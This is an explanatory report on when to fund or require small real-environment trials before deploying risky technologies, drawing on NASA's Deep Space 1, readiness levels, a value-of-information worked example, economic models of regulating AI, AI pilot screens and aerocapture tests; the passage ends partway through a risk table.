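# Funding and requiring low-cost real-environment trials before deploying risky technologies

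## What a low-cost real-environment trial is

A low-cost real-environment trial is a test in which people operate a risky technology, or a small version of it, under the conditions it is meant for, before full deployment and at a scale where failure would be tolerable. NASA ran one in 1998 for the ion engine, which strips electrons from xenon atoms and drives the charged atoms out through an electrified grid. The engine dates from 1959 and uses propellant about ten times as efficiently as a chemical rocket. Its backers spent years looking for a mission to carry it, but "nobody would take the risk", as the engineer Marc Rayman put it in Mail & Guardian's *Ions drive Nasa to deep space* (1998). So NASA built Deep Space 1, a spacecraft whose main job was to test the engine and eleven other unproven technologies in deep space. The engine worked, and NASA went on to plan a science mission, Dawn,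 around the same kind of propulsion, according to Universe Today's *Testing New Technologies... In Space*.

Rayman, Varghese and colleagues (1999), in *Results from the Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Mission*, point out that the first mission to use a new technology bears extra cost and risk, and that making the technology work takes resources away from the mission's science. A separate test flight spares every later user that burden. Deep Space 1 had to resemble later spacecraft only in the technologies it carried. Its managers did not necessarily regard the loss of the whole craft as a failure, provided that engineers could work out the cause, because proof that a technology is unfit for use also spares later missions the risk. Only high-risk technologies were eligible for the flight.

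Engineers use the term "flight demonstration" for this kind of mission, which flies mainly to prove a technology. It protects a high-stakes deployment, meaning a use whose failure would kill people, lose very large sums of money, or do irreversible damage.

### How it differs from other tests

Terrain relative navigation lets a lander find its position by matching camera images taken during descent to a map made from orbit. It went through most of the related kinds of test before it was used. *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023) traces it from a 1989 study to the landing of NASA's 2020 Mars rover.

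A simulation calculates what the technology would do. The navigation team brought extensive simulations of the Mars landing to its preliminary design review, where a NASA project must show that its design is sound enough to proceed. Simulations cost little to repeat, but they contain only what the modellers knew to put in. David Stringer, who directs a NASA test facility, writes in *Why Test Spacecraft and Delivery Systems?* that a model is valid only if someone has gathered enough data to make it so.

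A laboratory test uses real hardware in artificial surroundings. By 2013 the team had a working prototype and had shown in the laboratory that it processed images fast enough for a landing. In 2015 they flew it on a helicopter over many kinds of ground, and afterwards on a rocket that took off and landed vertically, with the system guiding the rocket to a chosen spot. Those flights were the real-environment trials, or as close to them as anyone could get without going to Mars.

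A low-cost trial comes before a full-scale rehearsal, while the people in charge can still choose another design or cancel the project. A full-scale rehearsal tests the finished system. In 2017, for example, NASA put the James Webb Space Telescope itself through cryogenic testing in a chamber in Houston before launch. This gives strong evidence about the hardware that will fly, but by then most of the money has been spent, and fixing a fault means taking apart a completed telescope.

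Staged deployment begins after someone has decided to use the technology. It widens use in steps, each conditional on the results of the one before. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, describes a similar approach called evolutionary acquisition. An agency takes delivery of a product that meets its minimum needs, then adds capability in increments, each of which has to wait for mature technology. Unlike in a trial, users rely on the product from the first step. In practice the distinction is not always clear. NASA sent a robotic leak locator to the International Space Station as a demonstration, and the station's operators later used it to find the likely source of a real ammonia leak.

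### The technology readiness scale

NASA grades a technology's maturity on a nine-point scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs). NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised the original seven-level scale in 1974, and the agency moved to nine levels in the 1990s, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. The table shortens the current definitions from NASA's systems engineering requirements (NASA 2023) and adds the dates Beauchamp and Frerking give for terrain relative navigation.

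| Level | What engineers have shown | Environment | Terrain relative navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principle | None | 1989: first study of pinpoint landing on Mars |
| 2 | A concept for using it, still speculative | None | 2004: concept for a proposed mission |
| 3 | Proof of concept, by analysis and experiment | Laboratory | 2005: matching of descent images to orbital images |
| 4 | A rough assembly of parts that works | Laboratory | 2007: software run on data from an earlier rocket flight |
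| 5 | A more realistic component that works | **Relevant environment enters** | 2013: real-time prototype |
| 6 | A prototype system or subsystem that works | **Relevant environment**, on the ground or in space | 2015: helicopter flights |
| 7 | A high-fidelity prototype that works | **Operational environment enters**; for spacecraft, space | 2015: two rocket landings |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified by test and analysis | Qualified for operation, possibly without leaving the ground | 2020: flight system passes its tests |
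| 9 | The finished system at work on a real mission | Operational environment | 2021: landing on Mars |

The scale depends heavily on the phrase "relevant environment". Beauchamp and Frerking define it as a specific subset of the operational environment that stresses whatever is new about the technology. It need not be the final place of use, and being outdoors is not enough to make a setting relevant. In the fourth row, for example, the data came from a sounding rocket whose flight imitated a Mars landing, but the software processed them afterwards, so nobody had yet shown that it could keep up with a descent.

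For some technologies the only relevant environment is the final one. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), the white paper that describes the nine levels, gives the example of a radiator that sheds heat through a spray of liquid droplets. Whether it works depends on the combined effects of weightlessness, vacuum and temperature, which no chamber on the ground can reproduce together, so even level 6 requires a flight. Mankins places the flights of NASA's New Millennium programme, which began with Deep Space 1, at level 7. He says many technologies skip this level, and he would reserve it for those that are critical to a mission and relatively risky. He says its purpose is more to give managers confidence than to advance research, and regulators and funders want trials for much the same reason.

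NASA and GAO disagree somewhat about how high on the scale a technology should be before a project depends on it. NASA's standard at the preliminary design review is level 6. GAO accepts level 6 as a minimum for starting product development but prefers level 7, and it considers a project below level 7 at that review to lack a solid technical basis for its design. The difference between the two levels is roughly one trial in the real environment.

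A readiness level is also easier to claim than to establish. Beauchamp and Frerking report that before NASA rewrote its guidance, technologists tended to rate their own work too high, flight projects tended to rate it too low, and NASA's centres differed among themselves. Their own showcase example is open to dispute. The evidence for level 5 came from a laboratory, and the evidence for level 7 came from a rocket on Earth, although they define a spacecraft's operational environment as space or the planet where it will work. Anyone given a readiness level as an argument for deployment should therefore ask what test it is based on.

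Some further rules limit what a level can tell a decision-maker:

- A level holds only for stated requirements. Hardware fit for Earth orbit may be unproven for the surface of Mars.
- A system can rank no higher than its least mature new part. Even where every part has passed alone, engineers must test the whole if the parts may behave differently together.
- A major change to a proven technology sends the new version back down the scale, while the old version keeps its place.
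- The level measures maturity, not danger. GAO is explicit that a readiness assessment assigns no level of risk to a project.

NASA dropped software levels from its best-practice guide because they were not standard among software engineers. However, its binding requirements still describe software at every level, and they override the guide where the two conflict.

### What counts as low-cost

Stringer proposes to judge whether a test is low-cost by comparing the money and time it takes with the losses from a failed mission and everything that follows from the failure. In 2009 NASA lost the Orbiting Carbon Observatory, a $209 million satellite, when the protective nose cone of its rocket failed to separate. In 2011 it lost Glory, a $388 million satellite, on the same type of rocket. Stringer blames the first loss on inadequate testing of the nose cone. If a proper trial of that part had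 cost $40 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have come to about a fifteenth of the $597 million that the two satellites cost, before counting the $468 million that NASA spent replacing the first. The first launch in effect tested the nose cone at about five times the price of the imagined trial, and it did not prevent the second loss.

Stringer runs a test facility, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He offers a rule of thumb, without data, that fixing a fault in developmental testing costs a tenth as much as fixing it in operational testing, which in turn costs a tenth as much as fixing it in orbit. The comparison he recommends depends less on the exact multiple than on the chance that the trial would have exposed the fault. The faults in his examples are already known, so he assumes that a trial would have found them.

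The cost of a trial rises steeply when it moves from the ground to space. Mankins estimates that reaching level 5 costs several times as much as reaching level 4. A level 6 demonstration costs a fraction of a level 7 demonstration if it can be done on the ground, but nearly as much if it has to be done in space. Level 7 takes a significant fraction of the cost of the finished system. Under NASA's guide, engineers should therefore test the smallest assembly that will answer the question, and move up to a larger one only where the connections between parts are new or the whole may behave differently from its parts.

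A low-cost trial must have a low price, and the losses if it fails must also be tolerable. Peter Ulrich, who directed advanced technology studies in NASA's space science division, told the Mail & Guardian that loading everything onto one mission had meant losing six or eight instruments, and years of work, to a simple accident. Bringing Deep Space 1 to the launch pad cost about $150 million, but no science programme would have collapsed if it had failed. An uncrewed probe that fails in deep space also injures nobody. A trial on a public road or a public network can have a tiny budget and still put strangers at risk, and their losses should be counted along with the budget.

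### Who can require, fund or recommend a trial

A regulator can forbid the use of a technology until its developer has carried out a trial. It can also permit a trial that the ordinary rules would prevent, under supervision and within set limits, which is called a regulatory sandbox. Public bodies can set similar conditions on their own projects. GAO notes that US law requires certain certifications before a major defence programme passes a decision point called milestone B. The Department of Energy's environmental management office requires readiness assessments for major projects that develop new critical technologies, though the department only recommends them for smaller projects. These rules require an assessment, not a trial, but a project that claims one of the upper readiness levels without having run a trial will have little evidence to support that claim.

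A funder can make a trial happen that nobody is obliged to run. It chooses the technology and can attach conditions to the money. NASA headquarters and the laboratory that built Deep Space 1 agreed on success criteria that included sending the results to interested organisations by March 1, 2000, so the team could not keep what it learned to itself. But a funder cannot make anyone use the technology afterwards. Christopher Stevens, who managed the New Millennium programme, told Universe Today that NASA had been unwilling to let software operate a spacecraft. By then his programme had validated such software in space, and his office was still working with the Mars programme on whether to adopt it.

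An advisory body such as GAO can only recommend, and agencies may adopt or ignore the best practices in its guide. Advice can still have large effects when it reaches someone with authority. After GAO criticised NASA for identifying and assessing critical technologies too subjectively, NASA's administrator asked for a new agency-wide guideline, which NASA published in 2020. An adviser who wants a trial to take place should therefore name the regulator who would require it or the funder who would pay for it.

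The powers to fund trials and to require them work poorly apart. If trials are required but not funded, the first user bears the whole cost, which is what kept the ion engine on the ground. Funding alone pays for trials by developers who come forward, but the others can still deploy untested technology.

### The questions to answer

Whichever of these powers the decision-maker holds, the decision consists of questions best answered in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

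1. Is a trial worth its cost? It is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. Otherwise its worth is how much better the decision is likely to turn out because the result is known beforehand, which economists call the value of information.
2. Does it test the right risk, or only the risk that is easiest to reproduce?
3. Who pays, if many projects would benefit and none would benefit enough to pay alone?
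4. When in the programme should it take place? The design must be settled enough for the result to apply to it, and open enough for the result to alter it.
5. How much operation is enough, in hours, flights or users, before silence from the technology counts as evidence of safety?
6. How do the people running the trial keep it from causing the harm that it is meant to prevent?
7. What does a good result prove about a version that is larger, newer or in more hands than the one on trial?

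## Deciding whether a trial is worth its cost

Stringer already knew the nose cone was faulty when he argued for testing it. Someone approving money for a trial in advance does not know whether there is a fault or whether the trial would reveal it, but can still compare deciding now with deciding after the result is in. The value of information is how much better it is, on average, to decide after the result. A trial is worth running when that value exceeds the trial's total cost.

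### A worked example

Suppose a technology brings a gain of 100 (in millions of dollars, say) if it is sound and a loss of 1,000 if it has a serious flaw. The chance of a flaw is 5%, and not deploying the technology brings neither gain nor loss. Deploying it immediately is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 on average, so a decision-maker who could not run a trial would deploy it.

A trial costs 2. It catches a flaw 80% of the time and gives a false alarm on a sound technology 5% of the time. The decision-maker deploys the technology if it passes and drops it if it fails, so there are four possible outcomes.

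| Technology | Trial result | Chance | Payoff | Chance × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Pass | 90.25% | 100 | 90.25 |
| Sound | Failure (false alarm) | 4.75% | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed | Pass (missed flaw) | 1% | −1,000 | −10 |
| Flawed | Failure | 4% | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 80.25, or 78.25 after subtracting the trial's cost of 2. Trying first therefore beats deploying at once by 33.25. This difference equals the expected loss the trial prevents, 40 (0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000), minus the expected gain lost to false alarms, 4.75 (0.95 × 0.05 × 100), and the cost of the trial.

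A perfect trial would let the decision-maker deploy every sound technology and no flawed one. Deciding this way would be worth 0.95 × 100 = 95, which is 50 more than deploying at once, so no trial of this technology can be worth more than 50. This ceiling is the easiest figure to work out because it requires no knowledge of the trial. A proposed trial that costs more can be rejected without further study.

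In this example, 54% of failures are false alarms. Dropping the technology after a failure is still right, because a failure raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to 46%, and deploying at those odds would lose about 400 on average. Deployment has a positive expected value only when the chance of a flaw is below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The detection rate is usually the hardest number to estimate, so it helps to calculate the lowest rate at which the trial is still worth running. The trial and its false alarms together cost 6.75, and each percentage point of detection saves 0.5, so the trial breaks even at a detection rate of 13.5%. It is therefore worth approving whether the true rate is 50% or 90%.

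If the chance of a flaw is 0.1% and everything else stays the same, deploying at once is worth 98.9. A failed trial would raise the chance of a flaw to only 1.6%, far below one in eleven, so the decision-maker should deploy even then. Since no result would change the decision, the trial's information is worth nothing and the 2 spent on it is wasted. A manager who declined to deploy after a failed trial would do even worse, averaging 92.7. Even perfect information would add only 1, which is less than the trial's cost.

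With these error rates and payoffs, the trial is worth its cost when the chance of a flaw is between about 0.9% and 31.5%. It is most valuable at about 9%, where deploying and rejecting the technology without a trial have equal expected value. Above that point, the technology would be rejected without a trial, so the trial is useful because it can show that a technology is sound, as Deep Space 1 did for the ion engine. A trial can also be worth its cost for rare flaws if they are bad enough. At a 0.1% chance of a flaw, this trial would be worth its cost once the loss from a flaw reached about 8,750.

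### What can make the result worthless

A trial result has no value for a decision that has already been made. This is why the order of flights before a crewed mission such as NASA's Artemis III matters. A result can also arrive while the decision is formally open but after the money has been spent, when turning back would cost so much that even a failed trial would not stop the programme. The decision-maker should therefore value the trial using the payoffs expected when the result arrives, after contracts have been signed and factories built.

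The cost of a trial should include its expected harm. If a flaw would do damage of 100 during the trial, and the chance of a flaw is 5%, the expected harm is 5, two and a half times the trial's budget. The trial in the example is still worth running, though its advantage falls from 33.25 to 28.25. But if a flaw could do its full damage of 1,000 during the trial, the trial would in effect be a deployment, and its expected harm of 50 would exceed the value of the information. Trials of AI agents have already harmed outsiders, and a developer who does not pay for such harm has little reason to count it.

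The 80% detection rate must also apply to the flaw that would cause the loss. A trial that reliably catches only some other flaw has a detection rate near zero for this decision.

### Fixing the decision rule in advance

In the example, all of the trial's value comes from stopping deployment when the trial fails. If managers deploy anyway after half of all failures, the information is worth about 17.6 instead of 35.25, before subtracting the trial's cost of 2. If they do so after more than about 94% of failures, the trial costs more than the information is worth.

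There will always be a respectable reason to override a failed trial. Most failures in the example are false alarms, so an engineer who explains one away will usually be right. The calculation already accounts for this, and stopping is still the better choice. But once a trial has failed, the people who built the technology will argue about that particular failure, which they know more about than anyone else. If the rule is written beforehand, they have to argue about the trial's error rates instead, before they know whom the answer will favour.

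Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, asks firms considering an AI pilot to name the observable condition for deployment and the condition for ending the pilot. A usable rule also covers results that meet neither condition. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, proposes a safety check with three outcomes: pass, fail and insufficient. "Insufficient" applies when the design would be safe enough if it worked as intended but the evidence cannot yet show that it does. The check also gives the number of further test cases needed to decide between pass and fail, so the pilot continues with a specified task.

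The decision-maker should write down a probability forecast of the result alongside the rule. In the example, the forecast chance of failure is 8.75%, with 4% from caught flaws and 4.75% from false alarms. Listing the possible results makes it clear that a trial is not worth paying for if the decision-maker would deploy after any of them. A recorded forecast also means that a developer who gave failure a 1% chance cannot afterwards dismiss it as a minor early problem that everyone expected. Over many trials, an agency can compare forecasts with results and learn whose estimates to trust, including its own.

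### Learning by using and learning by waiting

The worked example treats a trial as one event with known error rates. Several economists have modelled the broader problem of how fast a technology should spread while people are still learning what it does. Their answers depend heavily on how they assume people learn this.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that a technology with uncertain dangers should spread gradually, and that if its potential damage is large and grows with its productivity, it should be adopted more slowly the faster it improves. In their model, nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a random time, and some of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. Their numerical example starts that chance at 20%,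 with an average wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming. The estimate falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

The second figure is higher because a more productive technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay loses little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future. This result depends on damages being large, because faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output the technology produces.

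In this model, we would learn nothing from a small early trial that we wouldn't learn by waiting, because the disaster arrives at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption as a simplification and leave experimentation to future work. They discuss a "regulatory sandbox", but they mean a rule that lets low-damage sectors adopt the technology freely and bars the others until a set date.

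In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), by contrast, the main decision is whether to run a trial. A developer can release an AI system to everyone or first give it to a limited group (beta testing). The chance of learning something rises with the size of the group, quickly at first and then more slowly. In one version of the formula, testing on a quarter of the users needed to guarantee an answer gives a 50% chance of getting one. Even a successful test leaves some uncertainty, partly because short-run effects are an imperfect guide to long-run ones.

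Developers in this model are more optimistic than society, and the regulator cannot see how optimistic each one is. This makes a tax on harm ineffective, because a developer who expects no harm expects to pay no tax and hardly responds to it. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator can reach the best outcome for society in two steps, without knowing what the developer believes. It first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a beta test, and after a test it either approves the system or withdraws it.

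This is close to the power a regulator would want over trials, but two things limit its use. Because the model leaves out fixed testing costs, a regulator cannot use it to identify which trials are too expensive. Guerreiro and colleagues note that with such costs, some systems would be neither tested nor released. Their conclusion has also changed. In the 2023 version, they found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, and that testing came close to the best outcome only when developers were also liable for the harm they caused.

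Liability is the main alternative to advance requirements. The economist Joshua Gans argues that rules applied after harm occurs, especially liability, work better than advance restrictions in many situations. Guerreiro and colleagues summarise other work in which Gans assumes that people learn about harms by adopting the technology, and finds that this can justify faster adoption if adoption is reversible. Both arguments weaken as the possible harm grows, because a firm cannot pay for a loss larger than its assets and nobody can reverse a disaster.

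### When the developer knows more than the regulator

A developer usually sees the results of its own work before the regulator does, and may not share them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask what a regulator can do when it does not even know what the developer can learn. They assume that development cannot be undone, that the developer learns only by developing further, and that it always wants to go further than the regulator would with the same information. They then look for the rule that gives the regulator the best worst-case outcome across all the ways the developer's learning might unfold.

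The solution is to combine a fixed tax with a hard quota. The firm pays the same tax however far it develops the technology, but it may not go beyond a set level. Because the tax does not rise with development, it gives the firm no reason to stop early. If the firm still stops before reaching the quota, it must have received bad news about the technology, and the regulator would have stopped too because it is less eager than the firm to continue.

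The quota deals with the opposite case, in which the firm wants to continue but should not. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". If a technology's harms come as rare disasters, each step without one makes the firm slightly more confident, enough to take the next step, though a regulator with the same information would refuse. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this is the worst course learning can take under a wide class of rules without a quota, and they give examples in which the regulator's expected loss has no limit.

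Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator who is also learning should adjust the quota only when its own beliefs change. The firm wants to continue both when the evidence is strong and when it is barely good enough, so the regulator cannot tell from its eagerness which case applies. A regulator who raised the quota whenever a firm sounded confident would also raise it for firms with weak evidence. A trial whose results only the developer sees therefore gives the regulator no grounds for allowing more. Anyone who requires a trial should also require access to its data and have staff who can interpret them.

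The 2024 model deals mainly with learning by doing, or finding out about a technology by developing it further or using it more widely. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting, in which time passes while the scale stays the same. Learning by doing risks irreversibly expanding something dangerous, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits. The two can also depend on each other, since a side effect may appear only after many people have used a product for a long time. A short trial would miss it, as would a long wait without users.

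Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator resets as information comes in. At each date, the cap equals the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. The firm can choose any scale below the cap and pays nothing. They prove that this rule has the best worst-case outcome across everything the firm might learn and a broad range of motives it might have.

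They also prove that, for a technology with a finite number of possible scales, the cap is the only such rule a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. This matters for rules written in advance, because a threat to stop a programme after a failed trial has little effect if everyone expects the regulator to relent. The regulator would want to keep the cap at each date anyway. The theorems don't establish where the cap should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. To set it, a regulator still needs estimates of the kind used in the worked example.

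### Two tests for an AI pilot

Tewari considers a firm that can adopt an AI system now, wait for better models, or run a pilot while it waits. A pilot here builds skill in using AI, such as preparing data and checking outputs, and the firm keeps that skill when it buys a later model. The pilot beats waiting exactly when its price is no more than

δ × E[max(A(k + ℓ)M − I, 0) − max(AkM − I, 0)].

The expression compares the later deployment decision with and without the pilot's lessons. M is the quality of the AI models available later, k is the firm's present skill, and ℓ is the skill that the pilot adds. A is the importance of the task, and I is the cost of full deployment. E is the average over possible values of M, and δ discounts the future.

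Tewari's illustrative values are A = 1, k = 0.8, ℓ = 0.4 and I = 2. If later models reach a quality of 1.5, deployment loses money with or without the pilot, so the pilot adds nothing. At a quality of 2, deployment loses 0.4 without the pilot and earns 0.4 with it. At a quality of 3, it earns 0.4 without the pilot and 1.6 with it. In one of Tewari's cases, where the average quality is 1.8, the pilot costs 0.12 and would be worth buying at any price up to about 0.22.

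The formula leaves out the main reason to try a dangerous technology, which is to find out whether it is unsafe. Tewari assumes that the firm knows in advance how much it will learn, and in the model the pilot never reveals that the system is unsafe. The formula also omits harm to outsiders. It therefore suits a company worried about buying too early better than a regulator worried about a disaster. Tewari discloses working for a firm that invests in AI.

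Srivastava's approach is closer to the worked example. A reviewer first decides what the AI system may do during the pilot, and then whether the pilot is worth its cost. The second step uses two figures: the value of perfect information, which is the most any pilot could be worth, and the expected value of what this particular pilot could reveal. The two can differ widely. In one of Srivastava's examples, perfect information about a safety control is worth $1.14 million, while a test with 59 planted unsafe requests is worth about $365,000.

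Three invented proposals for handling customer refunds show how the screen works:

- An AI system recommends refunds to a human, who decides. The pilot costs $80,000 and its information is worth about $151,000, so it gets the money.
- A second system carries out refunds after a human approves each one. Its pilot costs $140,000 and has the most valuable information of the three on paper, about $335,000. It gets nothing, because the system would be too risky at its intended scale whatever the pilot found. The applicant has to redesign the proposal.
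- A third system issues refunds alone. Its live pilot would cost $200,000, and even perfect information would be worth only about $89,000.

The third system can still have a shadow run for $15,000, in which it processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. Reviewers can count the system's errors, but they cannot find out whether it saves money, because during the run it pays no refunds and saves nobody any work. The run's information about value is therefore worth zero, however long the run lasts. Srivastava would fund it for the information about errors, which could help decide whether the system may move on to a supervised live pilot. Srivastava does not estimate what that information is worth.

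The screen also guards against a pilot that passes because it is small. In another invented case, reviewers can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see. At the pilot's 300 refunds a day, losses stay within the firm's limit even with no checking, so a good record in the pilot is almost no evidence of whether the control will work at full volume. At the proposed 1,644 refunds a day, the firm needs to stop 75% of unsafe refunds, but the same reviewers would stop only 31%.

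These works differ in how much weight a decision-maker can put on them.

| Work | How people learn | Main result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Adopt gradually; more slowly if a very productive technology could do great damage | Theorems and a numerical example |
| Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026 version | From a beta test | Release or test, then approve or withdraw | Mathematical result in a preprint without peer review |
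| Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024 | By developing | Fixed tax and hard quota | Theorems |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026 | By developing and by waiting | A cap that moves with the regulator's information | Theorems |
| Tewari | From a pilot that adds a known amount of skill | A maximum price for the pilot | Proved conditions with illustrative numbers |
| Srivastava | From a pilot that measures errors, value or both | Fund a pilot only if its information can justify the cost | Prototype software run on invented cases |

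The theorems' conclusions depend on strong assumptions, and none of the six works contains a test against the record of real trials. Acemoglu and Lensman take their growth rates from a consultancy forecast and get their 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts. Srivastava's software passes 279 automated tests, which show that the code follows its rules, but Srivastava acknowledges that no one has yet tested whether those rules suit a real organisation.

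### The case against a trial

The losses from delay are often larger than the trial's budget. In the worked example, if waiting for the result shrinks every later payoff by the same proportion, deploying at once is better when that proportion exceeds 41%. At Acemoglu and Lensman's discount rate of 4% a year, payoffs would take about thirteen years to shrink that much, so an ordinary trial would still be worth the wait. For a technology that loses 30% of its worth each year to newer products, it would take about eighteen months. A developer who complains about delay may therefore be right, and should say how fast the benefits are disappearing.

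Rivals who deploy without waiting weaken the case for a trial. A firm that delays loses customers to them, and Tewari deducts such losses from the value of both waiting and piloting, which makes immediate deployment more attractive. For society, one developer's caution may prevent nothing, because a rival may release the same flaw anyway. In the worked example, the trial stops being worthwhile if the chance that someone else will cause the same loss regardless exceeds 83%. A regulator can bind every developer in its jurisdiction, which removes much of this problem at home but not abroad. A funder can publish the result, as NASA required for Deep Space 1, and rivals who would never have paid for a trial may still heed a warning about a flaw in their own product.

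The last objection is that people ask for trials to avoid deciding. Ordering another trial always sounds responsible, and the official who does so escapes blame for both a disaster and a refusal. Developers can also exploit this by keeping a product in a "pilot" while adding more and more users, so that it never faces the scrutiny of a full release. Tewari warns that a pilot without a rule for ending it can become a permanent expense, and observes that a firm with many pilots may be building skill or merely failing to commit. Outsiders can't easily tell which. The written rule should therefore include a date, a limit on the number of users, and the decision that takes effect if the date passes without a clear result.

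## Checking that the trial environment tests the risks that matter

How many flaws a trial catches depends partly on where it takes place. Suppose that in the earlier example, four-fifths of the 5% chance of a flaw comes from conditions found only at the place of use, and the trial happens somewhere else. If the trial catches 80% of the other flaws, it catches only 16% of the total, and its net value drops from 33.25 to 1.25. A pass lowers the chance of a flaw from 5% to 4.4%, but a manager who assumed the trial caught 80% of all flaws would believe the chance had fallen to 1.1%.

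NASA has faced this problem in deciding whether to test aerocapture, in which a spacecraft brakes into orbit by passing once through a planet's atmosphere. Engineers have studied the manoeuvre for decades, but nobody has used it at any planet. NASA is considering a trial at Earth, while the missions that would benefit most would go to Uranus and Neptune.

### How aerocapture works

A spacecraft arriving at another planet from Earth is moving too fast for the planet's gravity to hold it. Normally it fires an engine to slow down, which requires carrying heavy propellant across the solar system. In aerocapture, drag from the planet's atmosphere does most of the braking.

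1. The craft aims for the entry corridor, the range of angles and speeds from which it can still steer to the right exit. If it comes in too steeply, it can overheat or crash. If it comes in too shallow, it leaves the atmosphere with too much speed and escapes.
2. Inside the atmosphere it steers itself, because signals take too long to reach Earth and return. It measures its deceleration, estimates from that how dense the gas is, and keeps recalculating its path.
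3. Once it has lost enough speed, it climbs out, drops its hot heat shield and corrects any error in its course.
4. The new orbit still dips into the atmosphere, so at the far end of the orbit the craft fires a small engine to lift the low point clear.

A spacecraft can steer with lift or with drag. A blunt craft flying at a slight tilt produces some lift, and it can roll to point that lift up or down, as NASA's recent Mars rovers did before landing. Flaps or shifting weights can also change the amount of lift. A craft that steers with drag carries a wide skirt and drops it once it has slowed enough. It stays higher, where the heating is milder, but it cannot correct for anything unexpected after dropping the skirt.

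The benefit of aerocapture is greatest for distant planets, because propellant mass rises almost exponentially with the change in speed required, while the mass of aerocapture hardware rises roughly in proportion to it. Spilker, Borden and colleagues (2016), in *An Assessment of Aerocapture and Applications to Future Missions*, cite studies in which aerocapture increased the payload by about 15% at Mars, more than 200% at Uranus and more than 800% at Neptune. Those studies overstated the benefit because they assumed that the craft with the engine would fly the same route as the one using aerocapture. In a later study that used a better route for the craft with the engine, that craft still needed 42% more launch mass at Uranus. Aerocapture could also take two to three years off a 13- to 15-year journey to Uranus, according to Dutta, Deshmukh and colleagues, in *Investigation of Aerocapture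 Earth-Based Demonstration Options*, a 2025 study from NASA's Langley Research Center.

### Proposals that did not fly

In 1985 a leading review of the field predicted working aerocapture vehicles within ten years. NASA was then planning to test the technique at Earth with the Aeroassist Flight Experiment, to be released from the Space Shuttle, but the project overran its budget and ended in the early 1990s. *Aerocapture* (Girija, 2023) reports that NASA later planned to use aerocapture on its 2001 Mars orbiter, but chose a gentler method to save money and reduce risk after losing two other Mars missions. It also reports that engineers proposed test flights at Earth to the New Millennium Program in 2002 and 2006, and that NASA selected neither.

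The 2002 proposal would have cost an estimated $20–25 million, and reviewers found no technical obstacle that ruled it out. The craft would have travelled as a secondary payload on another satellite's launch, dipped into the atmosphere and come out into a low orbit. European teams proposed Mars demonstrators in 2003 and 2005, as did Japan's space agency in 2013. None of them flew. In 2023 a European Space Agency study suggested another demonstrator, with its own rocket.

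*A Low Cost Mars Aerocapture Technology Demonstrator* (Girija, 2023) proposed sending a 35 kg craft to Mars for under $30 million. The estimate allows $20 million for the mission, based largely on the cost of two earlier small Mars probes, and $10 million for development. The launch would be free because the craft would use spare capacity on someone else's rocket.

Girija chose Mars partly because it offers the mildest entry in the inner solar system. Peak heating would be about 30 watts per square centimetre, and ground tests have already exposed the heat-resistant skirt to more than 200. The mild entry keeps the price down but limits what a success would prove. The Langley team expects more than ten times as much heating at Uranus, so success at Mars would only weakly support Girija's hope that the flight would open the way to missions there. The riskiest part of the design is the release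 of the skirt, which Girija would test first on a sounding rocket, a small rocket that goes up and comes straight back down. Most of the $10 million would go on that work.

### What a flight at Earth could test

In 2022 the chief technologist of NASA's Science Mission Directorate appointed a team of seven to answer four questions about a proposed aerocapture demonstration flight at Earth before anyone committed to it. The agency's technology directorate had proposed a craft of less than about 200 kg. The team reported its findings in Dukes, Burns and colleagues (2023), *Report of the Aerocapture Demonstration Relevance Assessment Team*, often known as ADRAT.

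1. What are the main risks of using aerocapture at the outer planets? The team listed eight, and uncertainty about the atmosphere dominated them.
2. What would a demonstration need in order to remove those risks? To deal with even a majority of the technologies involved, it would have to fly at an outer planet.
3. Would a small craft in Earth's atmosphere reduce any of them, and what should it measure? It would not address them directly, but it would mature the hardware and supply data for checking computer models.
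4. Is it clearly better to demonstrate control by lift or by drag? It is not, because the better choice depends on the planet and on the orbit that the scientists want.

The table lists the eight risks and the team's ratings. The last two columns apply the report's discussion to each risk, which the team did not do.

| Risk at an outer planet | Rating | Can an Earth trial test it? | What else could reduce it |
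|---|---|---|---|
| The density of the atmosphere is too uncertain, so the planned path is wrong | High | No | Long-term telescope observations; an orbiter and probe at the planet |
| The heat shield has to be heavier than planned | Low | Partly: it checks how results scale from small craft to large, but in air | Testing shield materials in hydrogen and helium |
| Supporting equipment has to be heavier than planned | Medium | Partly: it tests packing and release mechanisms, but not a nuclear power source | A detailed design for a specific mission |
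| Covering all the uncertainties costs too much | High | Barely, because most of the uncertainty is about the planet | Better atmospheric data; choosing a destination |
| The shield behaves unexpectedly in the planet's gases | High | Only indirectly, by improving the models | Ground tests with traces of methane; instruments on a probe's shield |
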